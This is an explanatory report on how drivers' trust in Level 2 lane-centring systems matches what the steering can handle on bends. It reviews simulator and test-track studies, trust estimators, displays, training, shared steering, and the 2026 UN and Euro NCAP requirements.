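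In an earlier simulator study, the same team (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used a model to predict whether drivers would stop or go after a warning. The model had a precision of 95.56% (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) and a recall of 97.73% (the share of actual positive cases that it found). Researchers have to check predictions of trust against what drivers say, rather than against what the car did, as they can with stopping.

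All these scores depend on how common each answer is. For example, if drivers trust the car in 80% of the samples, a program that always answers "trust" is 80% accurate, even though it measures nothing and never detects distrust. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 score, a type of average of the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 89%.

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) reported an F1 score of 89.1% for a model that used skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements. The data came from a simulated Level 3 car that sometimes gave false alarms or missed hazards. As the invented example shows, even a high score needs to be compared with the simplest possible guess, though this does not mean their model was merely guessing. Ayoub and colleagues think such a model must perform better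 before it is usable in practice, and suggest adapting it to individual drivers.

### What happens when an estimator ignores bends

None of the ten earlier estimators that Jeevanandam and Jain list uses road curvature as an input. Two use the driving scene or road type, but they estimate workload, not trust. Akash and colleagues considered traffic and pedestrians, and Jeevanandam and Jain's own models use roadworks. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a method for choosing routes in which trust depends on whether the driver takes over and whether the car can handle an incident. A bend would affect that estimate only if it counted as an incident.

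An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the share of time a driver looks at the road is

0.9 − 0.5 × trust, plus 0.1 on a bend.

A driver whose trust is 0.6 looks at the road 60% of the time on a straight and 70% on a bend. An estimator that ignores the bend calculates trust there as (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.5, or 0.4, which is a third too low because the driver's trust has not changed.

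A Kalman filter spreads this error over time. The table uses the gain of 0.2 from the earlier example and assumes the filter predicts no change in trust between readings.

| Reading | Road | Share of gaze on road | Trust suggested by gaze | Filtered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Straight | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Bend | 70% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Bend | 70% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Bend | 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
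| 4 | Straight | 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | Straight | 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Straight | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The trust estimate is still too low three readings after the bend. On a winding road, the next bend would push it down again before it recovered.

This kind of error is dangerous because it hides overtrust. Suppose the steering performs well enough on this bend to warrant a trust of only 0.5. The driver's true trust of 0.6 is too high, but the filtered estimate after three readings is 0.50, so the driver's trust appears to be at the right level. The unfiltered estimate of 0.4 is worse, because a car that acted on it might reassure a driver who should be more careful.

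The car could correct for a bend by subtracting the amount the bend adds to the driver's gaze share, but that amount varies between drivers. If a bend adds only 0.04 for this driver, subtracting 0.1 gives a trust estimate of 0.72, which is too high. The car could learn each driver's habits from manual driving on similar bends, although people look at bends differently when the car is steering.

Even with a correction for each driver, gaze alone is not enough to determine why a driver looks at the road more on a bend. If a driver's trust falls from 0.6 to 0.4 there and the bend has no other effect on their gaze, they also end up at 70%, like the driver in the table.

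### Checking estimates against ratings

Ratings are an awkward standard for checking a car's estimates of trust because drivers give them too rarely. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 13 people supervised a simulated car through a normal drive, a hesitant one and an aggressive one with fast cornering, and rated their trust after each. Trust was significantly lower after the aggressive drive than after the normal one, but not significantly lower after the hesitant drive (p = .77).

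The aggressive car overshot corners, but it also hit kerbs and accelerated suddenly. A single trust rating for the whole drive cannot show which of these behaviours lowered trust, so researchers cannot use it to train an estimator to recognise distrust in bends.

The gaze data did not simply follow the ratings either. Total time in long fixations (over 0.4 seconds) rose from 134 seconds in the normal drive to 166 in the aggressive one and 229 in the hesitant one. An estimator that took long fixations as a sign of distrust would have wrongly picked the hesitant drive as the least trusted. The hesitant car made long stops and drove slowly, so its drive may have lasted longer and left more time for fixations.

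The same rating can also mean different things to different drivers. A trust level of 0.6 may be enough for one driver to use the automation and too little for another. Jeevanandam and Jain's model can learn each driver's threshold, but only after the driver has supplied ratings and switched the automation on and off a few times.

### New drivers, later drives and unfamiliar roads

A model that works for the people it was fitted to may fail for others. The Michigan researchers rightly tested theirs on new people, but four are too few to show how often it would make large errors. They concluded that the model would need adjusting to each driver. If the same people appear in both the training and test data, a model, especially one that uses demographic data, may learn which of them tend to give high ratings instead of how trust shows in their driving.

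In *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, Konishi studied people in a Level 2 simulator in two sessions a week apart. Their trust changed differently in the two sessions, although the analysis suggested that a single model might cover both.

For curves, the most important test of a trust estimator is how well it works on unfamiliar roads. Jeevanandam and Jain tested their models on a later part of the same drive, with more of the same kind of roadworks. To test an estimator on curves, researchers could fit it using data from straights and gentle bends, then try it on sharp bends with new drivers. Those drivers would have to rate their trust in the steering during or immediately after each bend. Researchers could then compare the estimator with a version that includes curvature and with a constant guess for each driver. If the estimator were no more accurate than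 the constant guess, it would be no better than asking the driver once before the drive.

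## What happens when automated steering fails and the driver trusted it?

Drivers who trust the automation tend to act late when it fails, and some do not act at all. The best test-track evidence is that 21 of 76 drivers hit an object they were looking at, and all 21 said they had trusted the car to deal with it. That failure involved an obstacle rather than a bend. The simulator studies of steering failures in bends did not compare drivers by how much they trusted the car, but they show that drivers have little time to hesitate in a bend.

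### An obstacle after half an hour of good driving

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track in Sweden. Each supervised a modified Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it followed another car almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

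For the first 30 drivers, the Volvo braked by itself. These drivers had received only brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

With the other 76 drivers, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen of them had read about the system's limits and 60 had taken classroom training. The instructions gave objects in the lane as an example of what the driver would have to handle. Drivers who looked away too much also got a message reminding them to watch the road. The reminders got them to do so, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed.

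In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time these 76 drivers' reactions. After the event, each driver had rated how much they trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives median times, counted back from when the car reached the object.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
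| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Hands reached the wheel (drivers not already holding it) | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Started steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

The remaining four drivers gave middling ratings, and none of them crashed.

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, because the object had been briefly visible from a crest before the car in front hid it again. The high-trust drivers then waited longer to act. But the 25 of them who avoided the object reacted almost as early as the low-trust drivers, so the high-trust group's later median reaction comes largely from the drivers who crashed.

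The ratings also have a weakness, because someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car to avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only that trust and crashing were associated, not that trust caused the crashes.

### Watching, holding the wheel and expecting to act

Nearly all the drivers had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, so looking away did not cause the crashes. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of them had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it.

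Pipkorn and colleagues explain this with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and acts when the prediction is wrong. As the car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's view. A driver who doesn't expect the car to brake acts as soon as this growth becomes rapid, but one who expects braking accepts more growth because it still fits the prediction, and may notice the problem too late. The theory is consistent with the drivers who were surprised early but steered late, though the experiment did not test it directly.

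Holding the wheel did not help. Half of the 60 drivers with classroom training had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were free to let go, and the hands-on group did not start steering any earlier (p = .53). The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it does show that drivers can have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel and still not be ready to steer.

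Holding the wheel may help more when the steering fails. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that their result might not apply to such failures, because a driver holding the wheel might reflexively resist a wrong steering movement. They cite an experiment by Llaneras and others in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road were then required to hold the wheel, which led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

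One of the Swedish experiments included a steering failure halfway through the drive. The car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. The track was otherwise empty, so some drivers may have thought the manoeuvre was deliberate or harmless.

### How little time a bend allows

Suppose that a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) reaches a bend with a radius of 400 metres, and the automation stops steering so that the car goes straight on. After t seconds, its distance from the path it should have taken is about

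(25t)² / (2 × 400) = 0.78t² metres.

The car is 0.8 metres off its path after one second and 3.1 metres after two. If it started in the middle of its lane with 0.85 metres to spare on each side, as in the earlier example, it reaches the lane line after just over a second.

The driver has to start steering before then, because the car is already moving sideways and must turn more sharply than the bend to stop drifting outwards. The table assumes that the driver immediately produces a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², which requires a hard turn but is possible on a dry road.

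| Driver starts steering after | Distance off path at that moment | Furthest distance off path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 1.6 s | 2.0 m | 2.9 m |
| 2.0 s | 3.1 m | 4.5 m |

To stay in the lane, the driver has to start steering within about 0.9 seconds. But after half a second the car is only 20 centimetres off its path, which a driver could easily mistake for ordinary wandering.

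On the Swedish track, the typical high-trust driver steered 0.8 seconds later than the typical low-trust driver. With the same delay on this bend, a driver could steer after 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8, and the car would then leave its lane completely instead of staying just inside it. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much trust delays drivers when the steering fails in a bend.

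### Steering that stops without warning

Researchers call it a silent failure when automation can no longer handle the situation and does not alert the driver. The cause can be a malfunction or a limit that the system does not detect.

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (2019), Louw, Kuo and colleagues had 30 people supervise a Level 2 car on a simulated British motorway at 70 mph with their hands off the wheel. The automation switched off 12 times for each driver. The only signs were a change on the dashboard display and a very slight movement of the car.

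| | Curves (1,000 m radius) | Straights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to take over | 1.52 s | 2.41 s |
| Times the car left its lane | 32 | 18 |

Drivers reacted faster on curves, probably because they could see that the car was no longer following the road, but the car left its lane almost twice as often there. A driver can react faster on a curve than on a straight and still be less safe, because the car drifts out of its lane so soon. Even on such a gentle curve, a car that goes straight on at 70 mph has its centre over the line after about 1.9 seconds, assuming a lane 3.65 metres wide.

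In one of the two drives, participants also searched for arrows on a touchscreen, and 35 of the 50 lane departures happened in that drive. Drivers took over after about 2.2 seconds with the touchscreen task and 1.5 seconds without it. The published text gives these averages the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it concludes that the task slowed drivers down. The other 15 departures happened while drivers were mostly watching the road and their only other task was to read out words on road signs.

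Drivers also reacted faster with practice, taking 2.2 seconds at the first failure and 1.6 seconds at the third. They knew from the start that the automation would fail. A driver who trusts the steering on an ordinary journey doesn't expect a failure, so their situation is more like the first one.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied a much sharper bend, with a radius of 80 metres, at only 8 metres per second (29 km/h). Twenty people supervised a simulated car with their hands resting on the wheel and pulled a paddle to take over. In the most severe failure, the car went straight on and would have left the road in 2.2 seconds. In milder ones, it turned slightly too much or too little and drifted slowly towards the edge.

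Drivers took over later when they had more time before the car would leave the road. In the researchers' statistical model, they took over after about 1.1 seconds when the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds, and after 2.7 seconds when it would have left in 4.7, a delay of about 0.64 seconds for each extra second available. Listening for spoken letters at the same time made them take over slightly later and, at the same distance from danger, turn the wheel about 12% less.

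In the experiment, the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but conditions were close to ideal. Each driver did 192 trials, and the automated steering went wrong to some degree in every one, so drivers had no reason to trust it. Mole and colleagues used their model to predict what would happen on a 500-metre bend at 60 mph, where a car that goes straight on is half out of its lane after 1.6 seconds. They predicted that if drivers reacted one second later than in the experiment, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of such failures.

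The 75% is a rough projection, because the extra second comes from earlier research on drivers who were not expecting a takeover request. It still shows how sensitive the outcome is to a short delay. An unsuspecting driver could easily lose a second waiting to see whether the car will correct itself.

### A car that reaches its steering limit in a bend

Steering can also fail in a bend while the system is still switched on. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, test-drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road. They found that a car could reach the 3 m/s² legal limit on sideways acceleration in a tight bend and cross into the oncoming lane. The car warned the driver to take over only after it had crossed the centre line.

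Researchers recreated this situation in a moving simulator with 32 people aged 24 to 46. The Level 2 car drove faultlessly for 8.7 km, then entered a bend with a radius of 190 metres too fast. With sideways acceleration limited to 3 m/s², a car can take such a bend at up to about 86 km/h. One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend by hand. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane.

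Of those 31, 29 had their hands off the wheel, on or between their knees. The researchers timed their reactions from the moment the front tyre touched the centre line. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin steering, and another 0.65 seconds to turn it as far as they were going to. The researchers put the total at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for a surprised driver who is already steering. They got the first range by adding the uncertainty ranges for the averages, so individual drivers varied more than it suggests.

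The car spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. When it crossed the line, an approaching vehicle was 2.75 seconds from hitting it, which left less than a second to spare.

Paula and colleagues attribute the drivers' hands-off posture to trust built up over the drive. That is plausible, but they did not compare trust between drivers, and the car allowed drivers to let go for 15 seconds at a time. More tellingly, all the drivers said they realised they had to act only when the car was close to the line or crossing it. By then they could not stay in the lane, however quickly they moved. Timing their reactions from the line also leaves out the time lost while the car drifted towards it.

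Half the drivers had experience with driver assistance and had read an information sheet about its limits, but they travelled almost exactly as far in the oncoming lane as the others (p = .80).

Automation seems to slow drivers' reactions on straight roads too. Paula and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Shen and others in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards oncoming traffic. Drivers took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer when using partial automation, compared with 0.69 seconds when driving manually.

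### What crash investigations have established

Crash investigations support the concern about overreliance, but their findings are not specific to bends. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found long periods of hands-off driving when it investigated crashes involving supervised automation. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* adds that safety investigators named drivers' overreliance on Level 2 systems as a contributing factor.

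One crash the NTSB investigated was a 2016 collision with a lorry near Williston, Florida. Like the Swedish experiments, it involved an obstacle that the automation did not deal with, so it cannot show how often drivers crash because they trusted the steering to follow a curve. Finding that a driver's hands were off the wheel also does not prove that holding it would have prevented the crash, since nine of the Swedish drivers crashed even though they had to hold it.

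Data recorded by cars may provide better evidence. Under a UN regulation that took effect in October 2022, new cars will store what their assistance systems were doing in the five seconds before a collision, according to Paula and colleagues. Investigators could use these records to check whether lane centring was on when a car left the road on a bend, but they would need other evidence to establish whether the driver had trusted it.

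## What helps drivers match their trust to the road ahead?

The best-supported way to match drivers' trust to the road is to let them see a car reach its limits and to give them instruction as well. After the Dutch ministry employees drove cars that sometimes strayed on tight bends, they trusted such cars less on curves and more in ordinary lane keeping. Displays, gentler steering and short lessons have changed what drivers prefer, how much they trust a car overall or what they do with their hands. But no study of these measures showed that trust fell on the bends a car could not handle and stayed high on the others.

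### Showing the driver what the car has detected

If a screen shows the road the car has detected, the driver can compare it with the real one. If the screen showed a straight road just before a bend, the driver would have to steer.

In two on-road studies, Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues at Opel, General Motors and the German research company WIVW explored a display meant to help drivers anticipate curves (*HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*, undated). The researchers preferred it to a simple indicator that turns from green to yellow to red as the system becomes less reliable, because such an indicator depends on the car's own assessment of its reliability. They expected drivers to struggle most when the system fails to detect its own limits.

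Each study had 24 participants, who sat in the left-hand seat of a right-hand-drive Opel and acted as drivers supervising a Level 2 car. A trained driver did the steering, and the participants wore a hat with a flap that hid the driver. In the first study, most participants said they would check the display before most of the 29 curves. Rittger and colleagues warn that people may have felt obliged to answer because a gong announced every curve.

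The second study compared two versions of the display along 21 km of motorway and ramps near Würzburg. Both showed a drawing of the road that could bend in 13 steps. One version based the drawing on the bend's radius, and the other on the car's expected sideways acceleration, which also depends on speed. Most participants preferred the radius version and rated it more useful (p = .022), though not significantly more satisfying. When participants controlled the drawing with a slider, they bent it more for sharper curves, but speed did not significantly affect how much they bent it.

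Three of the runs show what the preferred version leaves out:

| Bend radius | Speed | Sideways acceleration | Step shown, radius version | Step shown, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 383 m | 90 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 12 | 4 |
| 138 m | 80 km/h | 3.2 m/s² | 13 | 9 |
| 138 m | 100 km/h | 5.0 m/s² | 13 | 13 |

All three cases look almost the same in the radius version, although the last requires more than three times as much from the steering as the first. Lane centring that stays within the UN lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² might handle the first but not the other two. A driver relying only on the drawing would trust the steering about equally in all three.

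The participants' preference still makes sense, because a drawing of the bend's shape is easier to compare with the view through the windscreen. It should help a driver notice that the car has not detected a bend, but it does not help when the car has detected the bend and cannot turn sharply enough. A display might help in both cases if it drew the road's shape and coloured the bends that are too sharp for the car, but Rittger and colleagues did not test this.

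The researchers also did not measure trust, so their results show what drivers preferred, not whether their trust matched the road ahead. The car's position triggered ready-made animations, and the display never showed a bend that didn't match the road. They suggest testing what drivers do when the display shows a straight road before a sharp curve. Drivers would have to notice the mismatch before the bend, because they have less than a second to respond once the steering fails on a 400-metre bend at 90 km/h.

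### The car's own steering as a cue

The way a car steers also helps drivers understand what it can do, according to work by Price and others (2016) cited in *Trust in what?* (2021) by Ekman, Johansson and colleagues. This helps if the steering gets visibly worse as the car nears its limit, but steering that stays smooth until it fails gives drivers false reassurance.

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), 32 people rode in a moving simulator along a 5 km rural road with more than 30 curves. The car drove itself in four styles. The passive style limited sideways acceleration to 3.9 m/s² and moved away from oncoming traffic. The "rail" style followed the middle of the lane, while the sporty style cut corners and allowed up to 5.7 m/s². The fourth replayed the participant's own driving.

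| Style | Trust in the system (1–5) | Reliability (1–5) | Expectation of failure (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 4.07 | 2.15 |
| Rail | 3.89 | 4.16 | 2.28 |
| Own driving | 3.55 | 3.74 | 2.50 |
| Sporty | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.60 |

The study included no steering failures, so participants inferred the system's reliability from the ride. Trust was almost one point higher with the passive driving style than with the sporty one, but people who rode with the passive style learned nothing about which bends the system could not handle.

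Their distrust of the sporty style may have been sensible, though. By the researchers' formula, at its cornering limit the car aimed about 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane, towards oncoming traffic in a left-hand bend. That would put a 1.8-metre-wide car slightly over the line in a 3.5-metre lane. The car also slowed down to stay within each style's acceleration limit, so the higher trust in the passive style could come as much from its lower speed in bends as from its position in the lane.

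Haselberger and colleagues found that participants were less relaxed on curves than on straights overall (p = .010), but when they analysed each driving style separately, the drop was significant only for the sporty one. The Leeds simulator experiment also suggested that people react more to how a car takes a bend than to the bend itself.

Ekman and colleagues found a similar preference for gentle driving on a closed test track. Their 18 participants believed that a Volvo was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back was controlling it. The median trust score was 6 out of 7 for a defensive style and 5 for an aggressive one. The difference was significant in three of the seven traffic situations, but not at the roundabout, the situation most like a bend.

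Participants in both experiments were passengers, so neither experiment shows how a Level 2 driver would supervise a car that drives gently. But the results give manufacturers a reason to make steering feel smooth, whether or not it becomes more capable. Slowing down before difficult bends may be a better cue, because it reduces the demand on the steering and helps drivers notice the difficulty. However, drivers could wrongly conclude that a car that slows for some bends will slow enough for all of them.

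### What drivers learn from instruction

Instruction can tell drivers about a bend before they reach it. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested what happens when that instruction is wrong. They had 96 people drive a modified 2015 Infiniti for about 45 minutes on public roads in Virginia and then on a test track.

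Half the drivers had steering that stayed centred and could follow most curves. The other half had steering that periodically wandered between the lane lines and could not follow curves without help. Within each half, some drivers were told in training that the steering would handle most highway curves, and others that it might have difficulty with them. The training was accurate for half the drivers and misleading for the rest.

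On public roads, the odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time were about three times as high after the optimistic training (p = .048). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The steering's actual ability made no significant difference to what drivers did with their hands, so some may have kept their hands off the wheel when they needed to have them on it.

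Neither the training nor the automated steering's ability significantly affected how trust ratings changed. Ratings rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale over the session, even though half the drivers had a car that wandered in its lane. The drivers had little chance to learn about the hardest curves, because an experimenter switched the automated steering off before bends that were too sharp for it. This may partly explain why their trust seems poorly calibrated.

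Accurate training can also make drivers less watchful when it tells them the steering works well. On the test track, drivers with the better steering looked away from the road 6.4 percentage points more after the optimistic training than after the cautious training. With the worse steering, the type of training made no significant difference.

Midway through the track session, each driver was surprised either by a safety driver in the back secretly steering the car towards the edge of the road or by the car ahead swerving to reveal a slow vehicle. Training did not significantly affect how quickly drivers resolved the situation, and 13 of them did not react within six seconds. Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away less, but their trust ratings did not change significantly, so the ratings alone would not have shown that they had become more careful.

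In a 2026 simulator experiment in Japan, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation received a five-minute briefing and then supervised the car on a motorway for 15 minutes. One group heard only the basics, another learned how the system sensed the road, and a third learned about its limits. Trust rose by 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale in all three groups, and the type of briefing made no significant difference to the rise.

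At the end of the drive, the car ahead braked hard and an alert told the driver to take over. The typical driver who had learned how the system worked took over in 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the typical driver who had learned about its limits. Neither group differed significantly from the one that had heard only the basics. The limits in the briefing mostly concerned rain and fog. The drive had neither, so drivers who had learned to watch for bad weather may have relaxed.

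A lesson about sharp bends could fail in the same way, because drivers cannot measure a bend's radius or calculate the car's sideways acceleration. They need a cue they can recognise while driving. One possible rule is to steer by hand wherever a sign advises a lower speed for a bend, though the right rule would depend on the car.

Overstating a system's limits can also make drivers trust it too little. Russell and colleagues summarise a simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which people read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Those who had read about problems that never occurred eventually understood the system realistically, but trusted it less than those who had read a correct description. Drivers who read exaggerated warnings about lane centring could similarly leave it off on bends it handles well.

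Explanations alone seem too weak to correct the most dangerous misunderstandings. Instructions did not prevent the crashes on the Swedish test track, and an information sheet did not help drivers in the German bend experiment. A track or simulator demonstration on a few bends of different sharpness would let drivers connect the warning with what a difficult bend looks like.

### Steering together with the car

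With shared steering, the driver can turn the wheel without switching off the lane centring. Suppose a bend requires a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s² and the lane centring can supply only 3. In principle, a driver who is already steering along with the system only has to add the missing 0.5, while a driver who has let go of the wheel has to notice the drift, reach for the wheel and take over all the steering.

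Drivers who are holding the wheel don't have to reach for it, which took almost half a second in the German bend experiment. IIHS has suggested that systems allowing some manual steering may also help keep drivers engaged.

The car in the Virginia experiment shared steering with the driver, so small corrections did not cancel its automated steering. Every driver had the same system, so Russell and colleagues could not tell whether sharing helped. Many drivers took their hands off the wheel anyway, and shared steering can save time only for drivers who use it.

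Shared steering might also make trust harder to calibrate, because a driver who helps the car through every bend never finds out which bends it could have managed alone. In the Dutch road test, Toyota drivers who disagreed more often with their car's steering did not report less trust. Shared steering may therefore make misplaced trust less dangerous without correcting it.

A manufacturer could make the car's contribution to steering easier to feel, for example by gradually reducing its steering force as a bend gets close to the sharpest the car can handle. The driver would then do more of the steering before the car reached its limit. However, if the driver has let go of the wheel, the same reduction would make the car drift sooner.

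### Limiting where the system works

A car can also block automated steering on roads that do not suit it. This would remove one source of confusion. In the Dutch Tesla test, most drivers wrongly thought Autosteer was meant for a city road, perhaps because the car let them switch it on there. Super Cruise already works only on mapped highways.

It is hard to decide which roads are too twisty for lane centring. The twistiest of the Spanish rural roads would be easy to exclude, but the researchers worried most about roads of medium twistiness, and excluding those too would have ruled out almost half the segments they tested. If a car allowed lane centring on those roads, however, drivers might assume it could handle every bend.

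The car could show drivers which roads suit its automated steering, using a grade such as García's Level of Service for Automated Driving, or warn them before each difficult bend. To decide when to warn, it would calculate the sideways acceleration from its speed and the bend's mapped radius, then compare the result with the most its steering can produce. At 90 km/h, a warning given ten seconds before a bend would come 250 metres ahead of it.

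Such a warning would often come before a bend that the car then handled. In the invented example from the start, a warning before every sharp curve would cover 40 of the 49 failures, but 60 of the 100 warnings would be unnecessary. Drivers might learn to ignore the warnings.

In a simulator experiment by Lees and Lee, as described by Russell and colleagues, drivers trusted a collision warning system with many unnecessary alarms as much as one with only true alarms, provided that something on the road explained the unnecessary ones. Alarms with no visible cause lowered trust. A bend gives the driver a visible reason for a warning, so drivers may tolerate the warning even when the car can handle the bend. A car could also warn only drivers who trust it too much, but current trust estimators do not account for bends well enough.

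### What the rules require in 2026

UNECE's Regulation 171 already requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give a timely alert when they detect that the system is approaching one of its limits. The newest version, the 02 series, now lets a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC, a European road safety group, considers this change risky. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that drivers may have their hands off the wheel for these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere.

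The responsible UN committee adopted the new version in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). In a status report dated 17 November, GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the possible starting date for most of the recently adopted amendments to UN vehicle regulations. If the 02 series follows that timetable, the wider permissions will not apply before that date.

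GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the debate in the UN working party that drafted the changes. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. Norway's representative welcomed the improved rules on driver monitoring but feared that the hands-off provisions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

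Separate rules for motorways and other roads match the driver's role to the road only crudely, because they don't account for differences between bends on the same journey. The six ramps on the Würzburg route had radii of only 27 to 53 metres. Even at 40 km/h, four of them required more sideways acceleration than the UN limit allows. A driver who had rightly trusted the steering on the motorway would have to stop trusting it at the exit.

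Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, adds an incentive beyond the legal minimum by giving driver monitoring more weight in its 2026 ratings. Its *Driver Engagement* protocol (2026) covers brief and longer-lasting driver states and how the car responds to them. A separate protocol, *Assisted Driving* (2026), applies to assistance systems on highways and interurban roads.

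Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), manufacturers describe their driver monitoring in a dossier, and testers then check selected parts of it and evaluate the car on the road. Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the score for a feature that drivers have serious problems accepting. This discourages manufacturers from installing monitoring so annoying that drivers want to switch it off.

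Monitoring can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it does not correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do. Nearly all the Swedish drivers who crashed were looking ahead. To assess how well drivers' trust matches a car's abilities, a rating programme could let people use the car for a week, then show them a set of bends and ask which ones the car would steer through. Testers could then compare the answers with the car's performance on those bends.
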